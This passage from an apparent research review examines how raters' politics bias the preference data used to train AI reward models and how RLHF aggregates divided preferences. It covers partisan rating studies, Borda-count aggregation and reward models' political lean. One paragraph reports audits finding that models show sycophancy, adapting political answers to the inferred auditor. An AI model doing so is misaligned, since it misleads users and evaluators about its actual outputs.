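Raters' accuracy could also be checked against official statistics and other measurements instead of fact-checkers' verdicts. *Do you really believe that?* tested how people respond to real-world data on two divisive subjects. About 15% of Republicans strongly rejected the statement that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats strongly rejected the claim that an area's racial make-up is linked to its crime rate. Neither group's estimates stood out when participants had to give numbers with money at stake. Ratings of a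 broad statement can therefore make the parties look further apart on the facts than their numerical estimates do. But measurements can only be used to check claims that can be expressed as numbers, and a chatbot's answer about immigration or crime usually contains many that can't.

Some of the party gap is probably a real difference in accuracy on the items tested, but the size of the gap depends on who chose the items and who judged them. This problem affects the finding about balanced crowds less. If the fact-checkers' verdicts on political articles had a strong left-wing slant, a crowd that was half Republican-leaning should have agreed with them less on those articles, but it did not.

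### Single raters, one-sided crowds and balanced crowds

Individual raters make many mistakes, but they may make only slightly more when the news is political. Across all the studies that Pfänder and Altay analysed, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. This gap was 0.26 smaller for political news than for news about COVID-19, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.049). For news on other subjects, such as science and economics, the gap was almost the same as for COVID-19 news. These comparisons are between different studies with different headlines, and COVID-19 is hardly neutral, so the true effect of politics could be larger or close to zero.

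In the 14 papers that tested the effect of partisanship, people could tell true news from false about equally well whichever side it favoured, but they were more sceptical of both true and false news that favoured the other side. This scepticism lowered ratings of true and false news by a combined 0.78 standard deviations, or an average of about 0.39 per item, which is roughly a third of the usual gap between ratings of true and false news.

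A typical rater would still score a true headline from the other side above a false one from their own, but by a smaller margin. The two answers in a preference pair can have opposite slants, so a rater with this bias could choose the less accurate one more often when they are close in accuracy.

*Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians* (Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in Argentina. In the study, 180 committed supporters of two rival political camps judged 20 statements by politicians, 10 from each camp. Half of the statements were true. On average, people judged about 12 correctly and were no more accurate about their own side's statements than about the other side's. But they called about three more statements true from their own side than from the other side.

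*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, found no sign that raters favoured statements from their own party, though they did overestimate the truth of statements by speakers they liked. The Argentine study recruited only people who liked one camp's leader and disliked the other's, which may explain why party mattered more there.

Pooling the judgments of a politically one-sided crowd cancels out its members' random errors but not any slant they share. Allen and colleagues cite earlier experiments on climate change, immigration and unemployment in which single-party crowds judged more accurately than individuals, and mixed crowds did better still. How much accuracy a one-sided crowd loses seems to depend on its party. In La Barbera and colleagues' study, Republicans matched PolitiFact's verdicts 65.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% for Democrats and 76.1% for independents.

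All three groups did worse than the full crowd, partly because they were smaller. Given the make-up of the sample, each statement had on average about five Democratic raters, three independents and two Republicans. Group size can't explain the whole party gap, though, because there were almost as few independents as Republicans, and the independents did as well as the Democrats. In Allen and colleagues' study, which compared crowds of 26, the Democratic crowds agreed with the fact-checkers more than the Republican crowds did, but not significantly more than the politically balanced crowds did. These results come from American raters and a particular mix of claims, so the party gap could reverse on a subject where the misconception is more common on the left.

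Balanced crowds perform best overall, and there is no good evidence that they are less accurate on political facts than on others. They can still be less accurate than professionals, especially on recent news. However, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues found in *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments* that groups of 16 or more raters who searched for evidence first could outperform a panel of three journalists.

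Equal numbers from each side are also not enough if raters influence one another. Espina Mairal and colleagues had some participants discuss their answers with a partner and then drew crowds from the revised answers. All the crowds they compared drew equally on both camps. Crowds whose members had talked to a political opponent got about 15 of the 20 statements right, while those whose members had talked to an ally did worse than crowds with no discussion at all.

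Even the best crowds, made up of people who had talked to a political opponent, mostly got the same statements wrong as each other. Adding more raters from the same two camps, even in balanced numbers, would not have corrected those errors.

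## Why would the same rater do worse on a political question?

A careful rater could judge neutral answers well and political ones badly for at least five reasons:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Identity protection | The rater reasons towards the answer that their political group favours | Wording that doesn't turn the question into a test of loyalty |
| Party labels as shortcuts | The rater judges who made a statement rather than what it says | Hiding names and party labels |
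| Partisan cheering | The rater gives the answer that flatters their party, though they know or could work out a better one | Asking or paying for accuracy |
| Different information or trust | The rater reasons sensibly from different beliefs about the world or about sources | Evidence from sources that the rater trusts |
| No settled opinion | The rater makes up an answer on the spot | Narrower questions and a "can't judge" option |

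A single rating can fit several of these explanations, and more than one may apply to the same person. Most of the evidence comes from political psychology and survey research, where people interpreted data, answered factual questions or labelled political texts. Only the evidence on unsettled opinions includes ratings of chatbot answers.

### Reasoning towards the group's answer

According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, it can make sense for individuals to read evidence the way their group does, although everyone suffers when whole parties do it. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, so that citizen loses nothing by being wrong about it. But a citizen who disagrees with friends and colleagues may lose their trust or even lose work. The theory applies to few subjects. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial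 infections, for example.

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, 2013) tested the theory by giving 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study. Some were told the study was about a cream for skin rashes, and others that it was about whether banning concealed handguns raised or lowered crime. The numbers were the same in every version, but the researchers varied the column headings so that the right answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban helped and sometimes that it did harm.

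*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a later paper on the same kind of problem, gives this example:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in most cities of both kinds, but in a smaller share of those with gun control, so these figures favour gun control. Someone who notices only that 223 is larger than 107 or 75 will conclude the opposite.

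In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream question, party made no meaningful difference, and people with higher numeracy (skill and care in using numbers) did better. Among roughly the top tenth in numeracy, 75% answered correctly about the cream but only 57% about the handgun ban. Each participant saw only one version, so these figures compare similar people rather than the same person on two topics.

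Answers about the handgun data also split by party. Highly numerate participants whose side the data favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side the data contradicted. Among less numerate participants, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues argue that people stopped thinking when the easy but wrong answer suited their politics and looked again when it didn't, but only the numerate ones could then find the mistake. If so, hiring raters with more skill would widen partisan gaps.

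That last prediction has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, using the original numbers and five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, a politically welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points in the less numerate half and by 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the prediction, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.089).

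Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent team that reproduced the original numeracy result, in Australia, along with six studies that failed to and three with mixed results. In one of the six, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 western Europeans data about immigration. Participants' values affected how they read the data, but this effect was no larger among the highly numerate. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted data on topics such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and party made no significant difference. A topic can therefore be politically contested without distorting how people read data about it.

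The original researchers attributed such failures to small or unrepresentative samples. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, also questioned whether one early study was a convincing replication. Stagnaro and colleagues largely answer the objection about samples, because their sample was twice the size of the original and one of the original researchers had confirmed that the panel was representative enough. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* still describes the science as "hardly settled".

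A modest partisan effect probably exists on some subjects, and skill with numbers probably doesn't make it worse. Better reasoners should therefore make better raters on political topics too. However, Stagnaro and colleagues did not include a neutral subject, so their study measures slant but not how much accuracy falls when a question becomes political. If half of the right answers suit a rater's side, extra successes on that half could partly offset errors on the other half.

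The theory may also apply less to paid raters, because their friends will never see their ratings. But Kahan and colleagues' participants answered online surveys and had no audience either, so a habit of loyalty may persist without one.

### Judging the speaker instead of the statement

A party's name can change a rating even when the rater has no wish to defend that party. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer showed this in a 2018 experiment, which Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) describe and reanalyse in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. Ten people read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos published between 1986 and 2013, and classified each as positive about immigration, negative about it, or neutral or unclear.

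Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed all party names from the statements, then randomly gave each statement one of four party labels or no label. One person might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another read the same sentence beginning "We Greens".

The Green label raised the chance of a "positive" rating by 22 points compared with no label, while the label of the far-right FPÖ made ratings more negative. The labels of the two main centrist parties had no detectable effect, which suggests that people relied on the label only when it evoked a clear position on immigration.

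Most of the Green label's effect came from a 19-point fall in "neutral or unclear" ratings. People seem to have used the label to interpret vague sentences. This isn't clearly a mistake, because an "objective" immigration policy may mean different things to the Greens and the FPÖ, and someone who knows this may understand a real manifesto better. In the experiment, though, the labels were misleading because Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer assigned them at random.

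Hiding labels is an obvious remedy when raters judge short extracts. It is harder with preference pairs, because users often ask about a particular politician or party, and deleting the name would make both answers meaningless. Developers could still hide the name of a newspaper or politician that an answer quotes, but this may also remove useful information. Allen and colleagues' crowds were slightly better at recognising true articles when they could see the publisher. Replacing people with AI graders doesn't avoid the problem, since Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that language models relied on party labels even more than people did.

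### Cheering for the party

Some partisans give answers they don't quite believe. In 1988, for example, an American survey asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. The Democrats may have been misinformed or may have used the question to express their opinion of Reagan.

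In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tried to separate these possibilities by paying some survey participants $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They asked representative samples of Americans about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt in 2004 and 2008, when the Republican George W. Bush was president.

The researchers measured slant as the share of answers that were wrong in a direction convenient for the participant's party, minus the share that were wrong in an inconvenient direction. Without payment, 39.6% of answers were conveniently wrong and 28.1% inconveniently wrong, a slant of 11.5 points. With payment, the slant was 6.1 points.

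Asking people to be accurate reduced their slant about as much as paying them. In 2008, a third group was not paid but was told that the questions had right and wrong answers, that accuracy was really important and that they would see their score at the end. Their slant was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the paid group and 9.9 for people who received neither the payment nor the request. The samples were too small to measure these effects precisely, but both were in the expected direction.

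Asking people to be accurate made their mistakes favour their own party less, but left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, at 33.5% compared with 33.2% without the request. In a large, politically balanced pool of raters, less slant might make little difference to the average, because errors favouring each side already tend to cancel out. It would help more where most raters share a party.

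When the questions mentioned President Bush, answers were somewhat more slanted, and paying people or asking them to be accurate reduced the slant only about half as much, although this second difference could be due to chance. Raters may therefore cheer for their party more when a prompt for an AI model names a president than when it asks about the same economic trend without naming anyone.

Bullock and colleagues also found in 2015 that payment shrank partisan gaps, and they paid some participants for admitting they didn't know an answer. This option matters because someone who is guessing has no better answer to reveal. Prior and colleagues offered no "don't know" option and encouraged people to guess, so some of the slant they measured may have come from guesses based on party loyalty.

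For the same reason, these results don't prove that people were lying before they were paid. Payment may have led some to report what they already knew and others to think harder before guessing. About half of the slant in the combined surveys remained even when people were paid. The partisans whose answers stayed slanted may have held different beliefs, or a dollar or two may have been too little to change their answers.

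Developers can ask raters to be accurate at almost no cost. Paying them for accuracy requires reference answers, so it would work for a question about the unemployment rate but not for a choice between two essays on abortion. A developer could mix a few factual items in with the rest and pay a bonus for accuracy on those, without revealing which they were. Whether this would make raters more careful about the other items is unknown.

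### Honest differences in background beliefs

Partisan gaps can also arise when nobody is trying to favour a party. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, explains how:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose two raters read a study concluding that a handgun ban reduced crime, and both think such a study is three times as likely to appear if bans work as if they don't. The first rater was 70% confident beforehand that bans work (odds of 7 to 3). Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 7 to 1, or 88%. The second was 20% confident (odds of 1 to 4) and ends at 3 to 4, or 43%. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree about whether the claim is more likely true than false.

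Differences in trust have a similar effect. If both raters start at 50% but one believes the study's publisher would have reported the same result whatever the facts, that rater's likelihood ratio is 1 and they stay at 50%. The other rater still uses a ratio of 3 and moves to 75%. The two would then disagree about whether the study supports a chatbot answer that cites it.

Kahan and colleagues asked participants what a table showed, not whether gun bans work in reality, so prior beliefs had no bearing on the right answer. But expectations could still affect how carefully people checked their first impression. A participant with average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed a ban increasing crime than when they showed a ban reducing it. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people on both sides expected a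 ban to fail.

Stagnaro and colleagues measured prior beliefs directly and found that participants were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer matched what they already believed about the subject. Controlling for these beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so they don't seem to explain most of the partisan effect. However, a few survey questions may measure prior beliefs poorly, in which case some of their influence would be wrongly attributed to political identity.

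If raters disagree because they know different things, paying them for accuracy should have little effect, since they are already answering honestly. Showing them evidence should help, but only if they trust its source. A fact-checker's verdict may not persuade a rater who thinks fact-checkers are biased, but official figures might. Pooling raters from both sides should also help, because each side may know something the other doesn't.

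### Answers without a settled opinion

Some people have no opinion to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave very different answers. He concluded that many of them had no real view and had answered only because someone asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences.

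Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in AI training data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same model's answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then sorted the cases by content and by likely cause:

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as greetings | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
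| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Subjective, such as advice on free time | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Tasks, such as writing a story | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 5 (11%) |

One of the value-laden cases concerned whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model. The chatbot declined to give a strong opinion, and the same rater scored its answer 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest the answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But they could think of no good reason for a rater to score a correct factual explanation 89 one time and 15 another, so they called this a non-attitude.

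These cases show that neutral prompts can also produce noisy data. More than half of the 44 involved greetings, other generic exchanges or factual questions, and only four were value-laden. But this doesn't mean that people rate neutral content less consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only the inconsistent repeats, so the table doesn't show how often people gave the same score twice to a greeting or a political answer. People are also much more likely to type "Hello" twice than to repeat a particular political question. And because the researchers considered the content when deciding what caused each inconsistency, the link between value-laden prompts and constructed preferences partly results from how they classified the cases.

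It is also unclear how often raters in PRISM were inconsistent overall. Among 683 pairs of ratings that the same person gave to near-identical material, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. But Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical rater was inconsistent on more than half of similar pairs, and in a separate check, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. Those 43,933 pairs probably include different chatbots' answers to the same prompt, since PRISM has up to four answers to each opening prompt and could contain about 48,000 such pairs. Raters were supposed to score answers differently if their quality differed, so those differences would not be inconsistencies.

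Ghafouri and colleagues used their second dataset, PluriHarms, to test the effect of wording on ratings of harm. In it, they found three pairs of prompts that, in their view, made the same request in different words:

| Subject of the two prompts | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% |
| Taking an app apart to find security flaws | 22.2% |
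| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24.2% |

Here the most mundane subject produced the most consistent ratings, unlike the greetings in PRISM. But nearly everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, so their scores had little room to differ. On the reactor prompts, the average score also differed by 15 points between the two wordings, and adding more raters would not remove that shared shift. The shift might not be an error, because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others could reasonably see one reactor prompt as more dangerous. None of the three subjects is a standard party dispute, so the test provides little evidence about politics.

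The 18.6% figure for majority harm verdicts that changed after filtering may overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. In simulations that drew five raters for each prompt, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they kept only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to count both sets of changes. If so, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts.

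The measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary across prompts on the same theme with how much they vary across random prompts. A rater who judges some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous could therefore look less consistent than one who calls them all dangerous. This might partly explain why the "inconsistent" raters were more lenient. Filtering them out could remove careful judgements as well as careless ones.

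Raters' politics, age and education explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers could not screen out inconsistent people by their background. They could instead repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers could also let raters say they can't judge, or ask separately about qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

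Asking raters the same question more than once would help distinguish this explanation from the others. Someone with no settled opinion will often change their answer, while a committed partisan may give the same slanted answer every time. A rater who passes a consistency check may therefore still be biased.

### When political motivation and accuracy go together

*Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, by Martel, Allen and colleagues, found evidence against the idea that the best raters are people who care little about politics. In late 2022, the researchers showed 2,380 Americans a simulated social media feed of true and false headlines, along with some about entertainment. Participants could flag any headline they thought was false, but had to explain why. The researchers also studied Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers add corrections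 to misleading posts.

More politically motivated people flagged more content and aimed more of their flags at the other side. But they were at least as good as less politically motivated people at flagging false content rather than true content.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a feed contains equal numbers of true and false headlines favouring each party. A less political user flags 10% of the false headlines and 5% of the true ones, whichever party they favour. A more political user flags headlines that favour their own party at the same rates, but flags 40% of the false headlines and 15% of the true ones that favour the other party. Overall, the second user flags 25% of false headlines and 10% of true ones. The second user is clearly biased, yet the gap between their two overall rates is 15 points, compared with 5 for the first user.

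Prior and colleagues similarly found that, without payment or a request for accuracy, people who knew more about politics gave more correct answers about the economy, but their mistakes were more slanted towards their own party. With either incentive, the link between knowledge and slant disappeared. Excluding politically engaged raters could therefore remove useful knowledge, while asking them to be accurate might reduce their bias.

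However, people who flag headlines can choose which ones to judge, and Martel and colleagues argue that partisan feeling helps by motivating them to make the effort. A rater comparing chatbot answers usually has to judge every pair, so the extra motivation may help less, while the partisan slant remains. The study also compared people who already differed in how political they were, and the more political ones may have done better because they were better informed. A partisan with a good overall score can still miss some kinds of error. In the invented example, the more political user misses 90% of the false headlines that favour their own party, and only someone with different loyalties is likely to flag those.

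## What does a reward model learn from ratings on contested questions?

On a contested question, a reward model learns a mixture of its raters' views, and the mixture depends on how many raters came from each side. Suppose two groups compare two answers about gun control. Members of group A prefer answer 1 with probability 0.9, and members of group B prefer it with probability 0.1. If 70% of the raters belong to group A, the share of comparisons that answer 1 wins is

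0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that fits this share is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.66/0.34), which is also about 0.66. The table compares this question with a neutral one on which both groups prefer answer 1 with probability 0.9.

| Raters from group A | Gun control: answer 1 wins | Gun control: score gap | Neutral: answer 1 wins | Neutral: score gap |
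|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.2 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.66 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 34% | −0.66 | 90% | 2.2 |

The developer's choice of raters doesn't affect the gap on the neutral question, but it mostly determines the gap on gun control. If the dispute is about a fact and answer 1 is accurate, a pool with only 30% of its raters from group A teaches the reward model to prefer the inaccurate answer.

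An evenly divided pool of raters produces a gap of zero between the two answers' scores, just as if every rater had tossed a coin. The ratings then push the language model in neither direction, so its answer depends on what it learned before it was trained on them.

Developers often collect several ratings for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, so the record for a single pair is the same whether the vote was split 66–34 or unanimous. With the 70% pool, a third of individual judgements favour answer 2, but a panel of five raters chooses answer 1 about 78% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 95%. Over many similar pairs, the gap that best fits the majority labels is therefore about 1.3 for panels of five and 3.0 for panels of 25.

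Reinforcement learning can exaggerate even an accurate gap between two answers' scores. In the standard mathematics of RLHF, set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(β × score gap), where β controls how strongly the scores count. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer before training, a gap of 0.66 makes it give the higher-scoring one 66% of the time when β is 1, but about 96% of the time when β is 5. A divided group of raters can therefore produce a chatbot that nearly always takes one side.

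### Combining groups by a voting rule

When there are more than two possible answers, standard training combines the groups' preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training follows this rule, assuming unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers. Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, matches the observed one. An answer that wins more often on average therefore gets a higher score.

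The proof covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input. A rater's politics is an example, because the input includes the prompt and the answer but not who rated them.

The Borda count ignores how much a choice matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these students make up 80% of users, and each gains 1 point when the chatbot leaves the grant out. Each of the other users gains 10 points when the chatbot mentions it. Users would then gain an average of 2 points if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0.8 if it doesn't. But the comparisons show only an 80–20 majority, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

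Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, because they don't contain enough information about how strongly people feel. They warn that giving more weight to strong feelings would let the people with the most extreme preferences gain the most influence. On political topics, those people could be the most committed partisans.

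Standard training works better when the hidden context is ordinary noise that affects every answer in the same random way. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. This reasonably describes tired or careless raters on a neutral question, but not a political split, where party loyalty raises the scores of some answers and lowers the scores of others.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 100 people rank three answers about a carbon tax:

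| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Supportive | Balanced | Opposed |
| 45 | Opposed | Balanced | Supportive |

If everyone is honest, the supportive answer wins 55% of its comparisons, the balanced one 50% and the opposed one 45%. But if 11 of the 45 opponents pretend to like the balanced answer best, its win rate rises to 55.5% and it ranks first, which all 45 prefer to the supportive answer ranking first. Paid raters who see one pair at a time are unlikely to plan this. The risk is greater when a developer learns from the public's feedback, because an organised group could coordinate its votes.

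Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, has the same weakness. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that it also follows the Borda count, and that the winner can depend on which alternatives the developer happened to include. In one of their examples, two equally large groups value three answers as follows:

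| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. But the groups split almost evenly between answers 1 and 2, so comparisons with answer 3 can decide the ranking, and answer 1 does better than answer 2 in those. DPO ranks answer 2 highest when answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but ranks answer 1 highest when answer 3 makes up 4%. Collecting more ratings would not remove this effect.

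The Borda count can also favour an answer that is no group's first choice. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated how highly Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party valued each response. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' favourite, had the highest average value. Changing how often each alternative appeared also changed the Borda winner.

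The example is artificial, because people were reporting their own plans rather than rating a chatbot and because the researchers chose the question to make their point. But it shows that a middling result isn't necessarily a fair compromise. Developers can partly correct for such problems if they know which ratings came from the same person, but not if the ratings are anonymous.

### How reward models handle real disagreements

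The theory assumes unlimited data, whereas a real reward model is trained on a few ratings per pair and must predict how people would judge new answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models detect when people disagree, using MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each).

Length, unclear requests and refusals explain many of the disagreements in these datasets. Format, taste and errors also cause some, and raters could disagree about a single pair for several reasons.

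| Likely cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
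| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors in the answers contributed to at most a quarter of the disputes, so treating the minority's choice as a mistake would usually be wrong. But the classification is a matter of judgement, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59) when they classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset.

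Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers. One model learned to predict the 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2, combined into a single score for each answer. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.34 points, nearly as much as the 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner.

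Skywork, a large reward model that scored well on standard tests, favored one answer even when most raters had called the pair a tie. It gave its preferred answer an average winning probability of 0.76 on those MultiPref pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs where raters agreed.

Keeping every rating instead of the majority's choice made the models less confident in general, including on pairs where raters agreed. For the Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref, the average winning probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The models still did not identify which pairs would divide people. The AUC here is the chance that a model marks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. When a small score gap was used as the sign of a dispute, the Bradley–Terry models' AUC was only 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

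When a reward model gives each answer a single score, it is hard to tell disagreement from indifference, because a small gap between two scores can mean either. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts an average and a spread, then uses them to estimate what share of raters would call two answers tied, slightly prefer one or strongly prefer one. It is trained to match the actual shares. Another version predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, and classifies an answer as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s.

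These models raised the AUC by about 0.16, to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The version with an average and a spread predicted which answer people preferred as well as the ordinary models did. But with an AUC of 0.65, the model still ranks a divisive pair below an agreed one about a third of the time. Few of the disputes were political, so the models might do better or worse on political topics, where disagreement may follow more recognisable patterns.

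### Political slant without political raters

Many language models lean left on political tests, and left-leaning raters are an obvious possible cause. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios about issues such as labour unions and sanctuary cities. AI graders scored the answers from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. However, the graders scored a deliberately balanced answer at 15.5, so part of the apparent lean came from the grading.

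*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six models with American survey respondents. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 75–82% of the questions that most divided the parties. The paper argues that such tests partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. The size of the lean is therefore uncertain, although it appears in several tests.

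Raters could produce a lean like this, as the two-group example shows, and liberals and conservatives do rate some qualities of chatbot answers differently. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model can also lean left without learning from anyone's preferences. They first used three public reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, to score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

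The researchers then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts, including science questions and claims based on Wikipedia, and three sizes of Pythia, an open language model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model favoured the left-leaning statements.

Political facts in the training data could not easily explain this lean, because the researchers found few and removed them. They also trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share a style. It showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets, but no clear pattern on the other three.

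One possible explanation is that left-leaning positions are more accurate on some topics. On climate change, for example, a rater who always chose the more accurate answer would often reward a position more common among Democrats. A reward model trained on those choices would lean left even if no rater were biased. The results by topic only partly fit this explanation. The table shows how much higher the left-leaning statement scored on each topic, calculated by adding coefficients from Fulay and colleagues' regression. A minus sign means the right-leaning statement scored higher. The columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

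| Topic | Reward models trained on preferences | Reward models trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The lean of the models trained on facts was stronger on labour unions, largely a value question, than on climate change. Accuracy doesn't explain this pattern well, because a lean caused by accuracy should be strongest on topics with a well-established factual answer. The explanation fits the preference-trained models better, since their lean was strongest on climate change.

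The test statements may also have contributed to the lean, because the language model GPT-3.5 wrote all of them and could have made the left-leaning ones more appealing. One left-leaning statement was that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as any other citizen, which many conservatives would also accept. Fulay and colleagues did not settle what caused the lean.

### What a reward model inherits

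A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it may keep the language model's preferences. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest. The underlying language models showed the same difference, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

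Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data to see whether ratings could remove this difference. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs.

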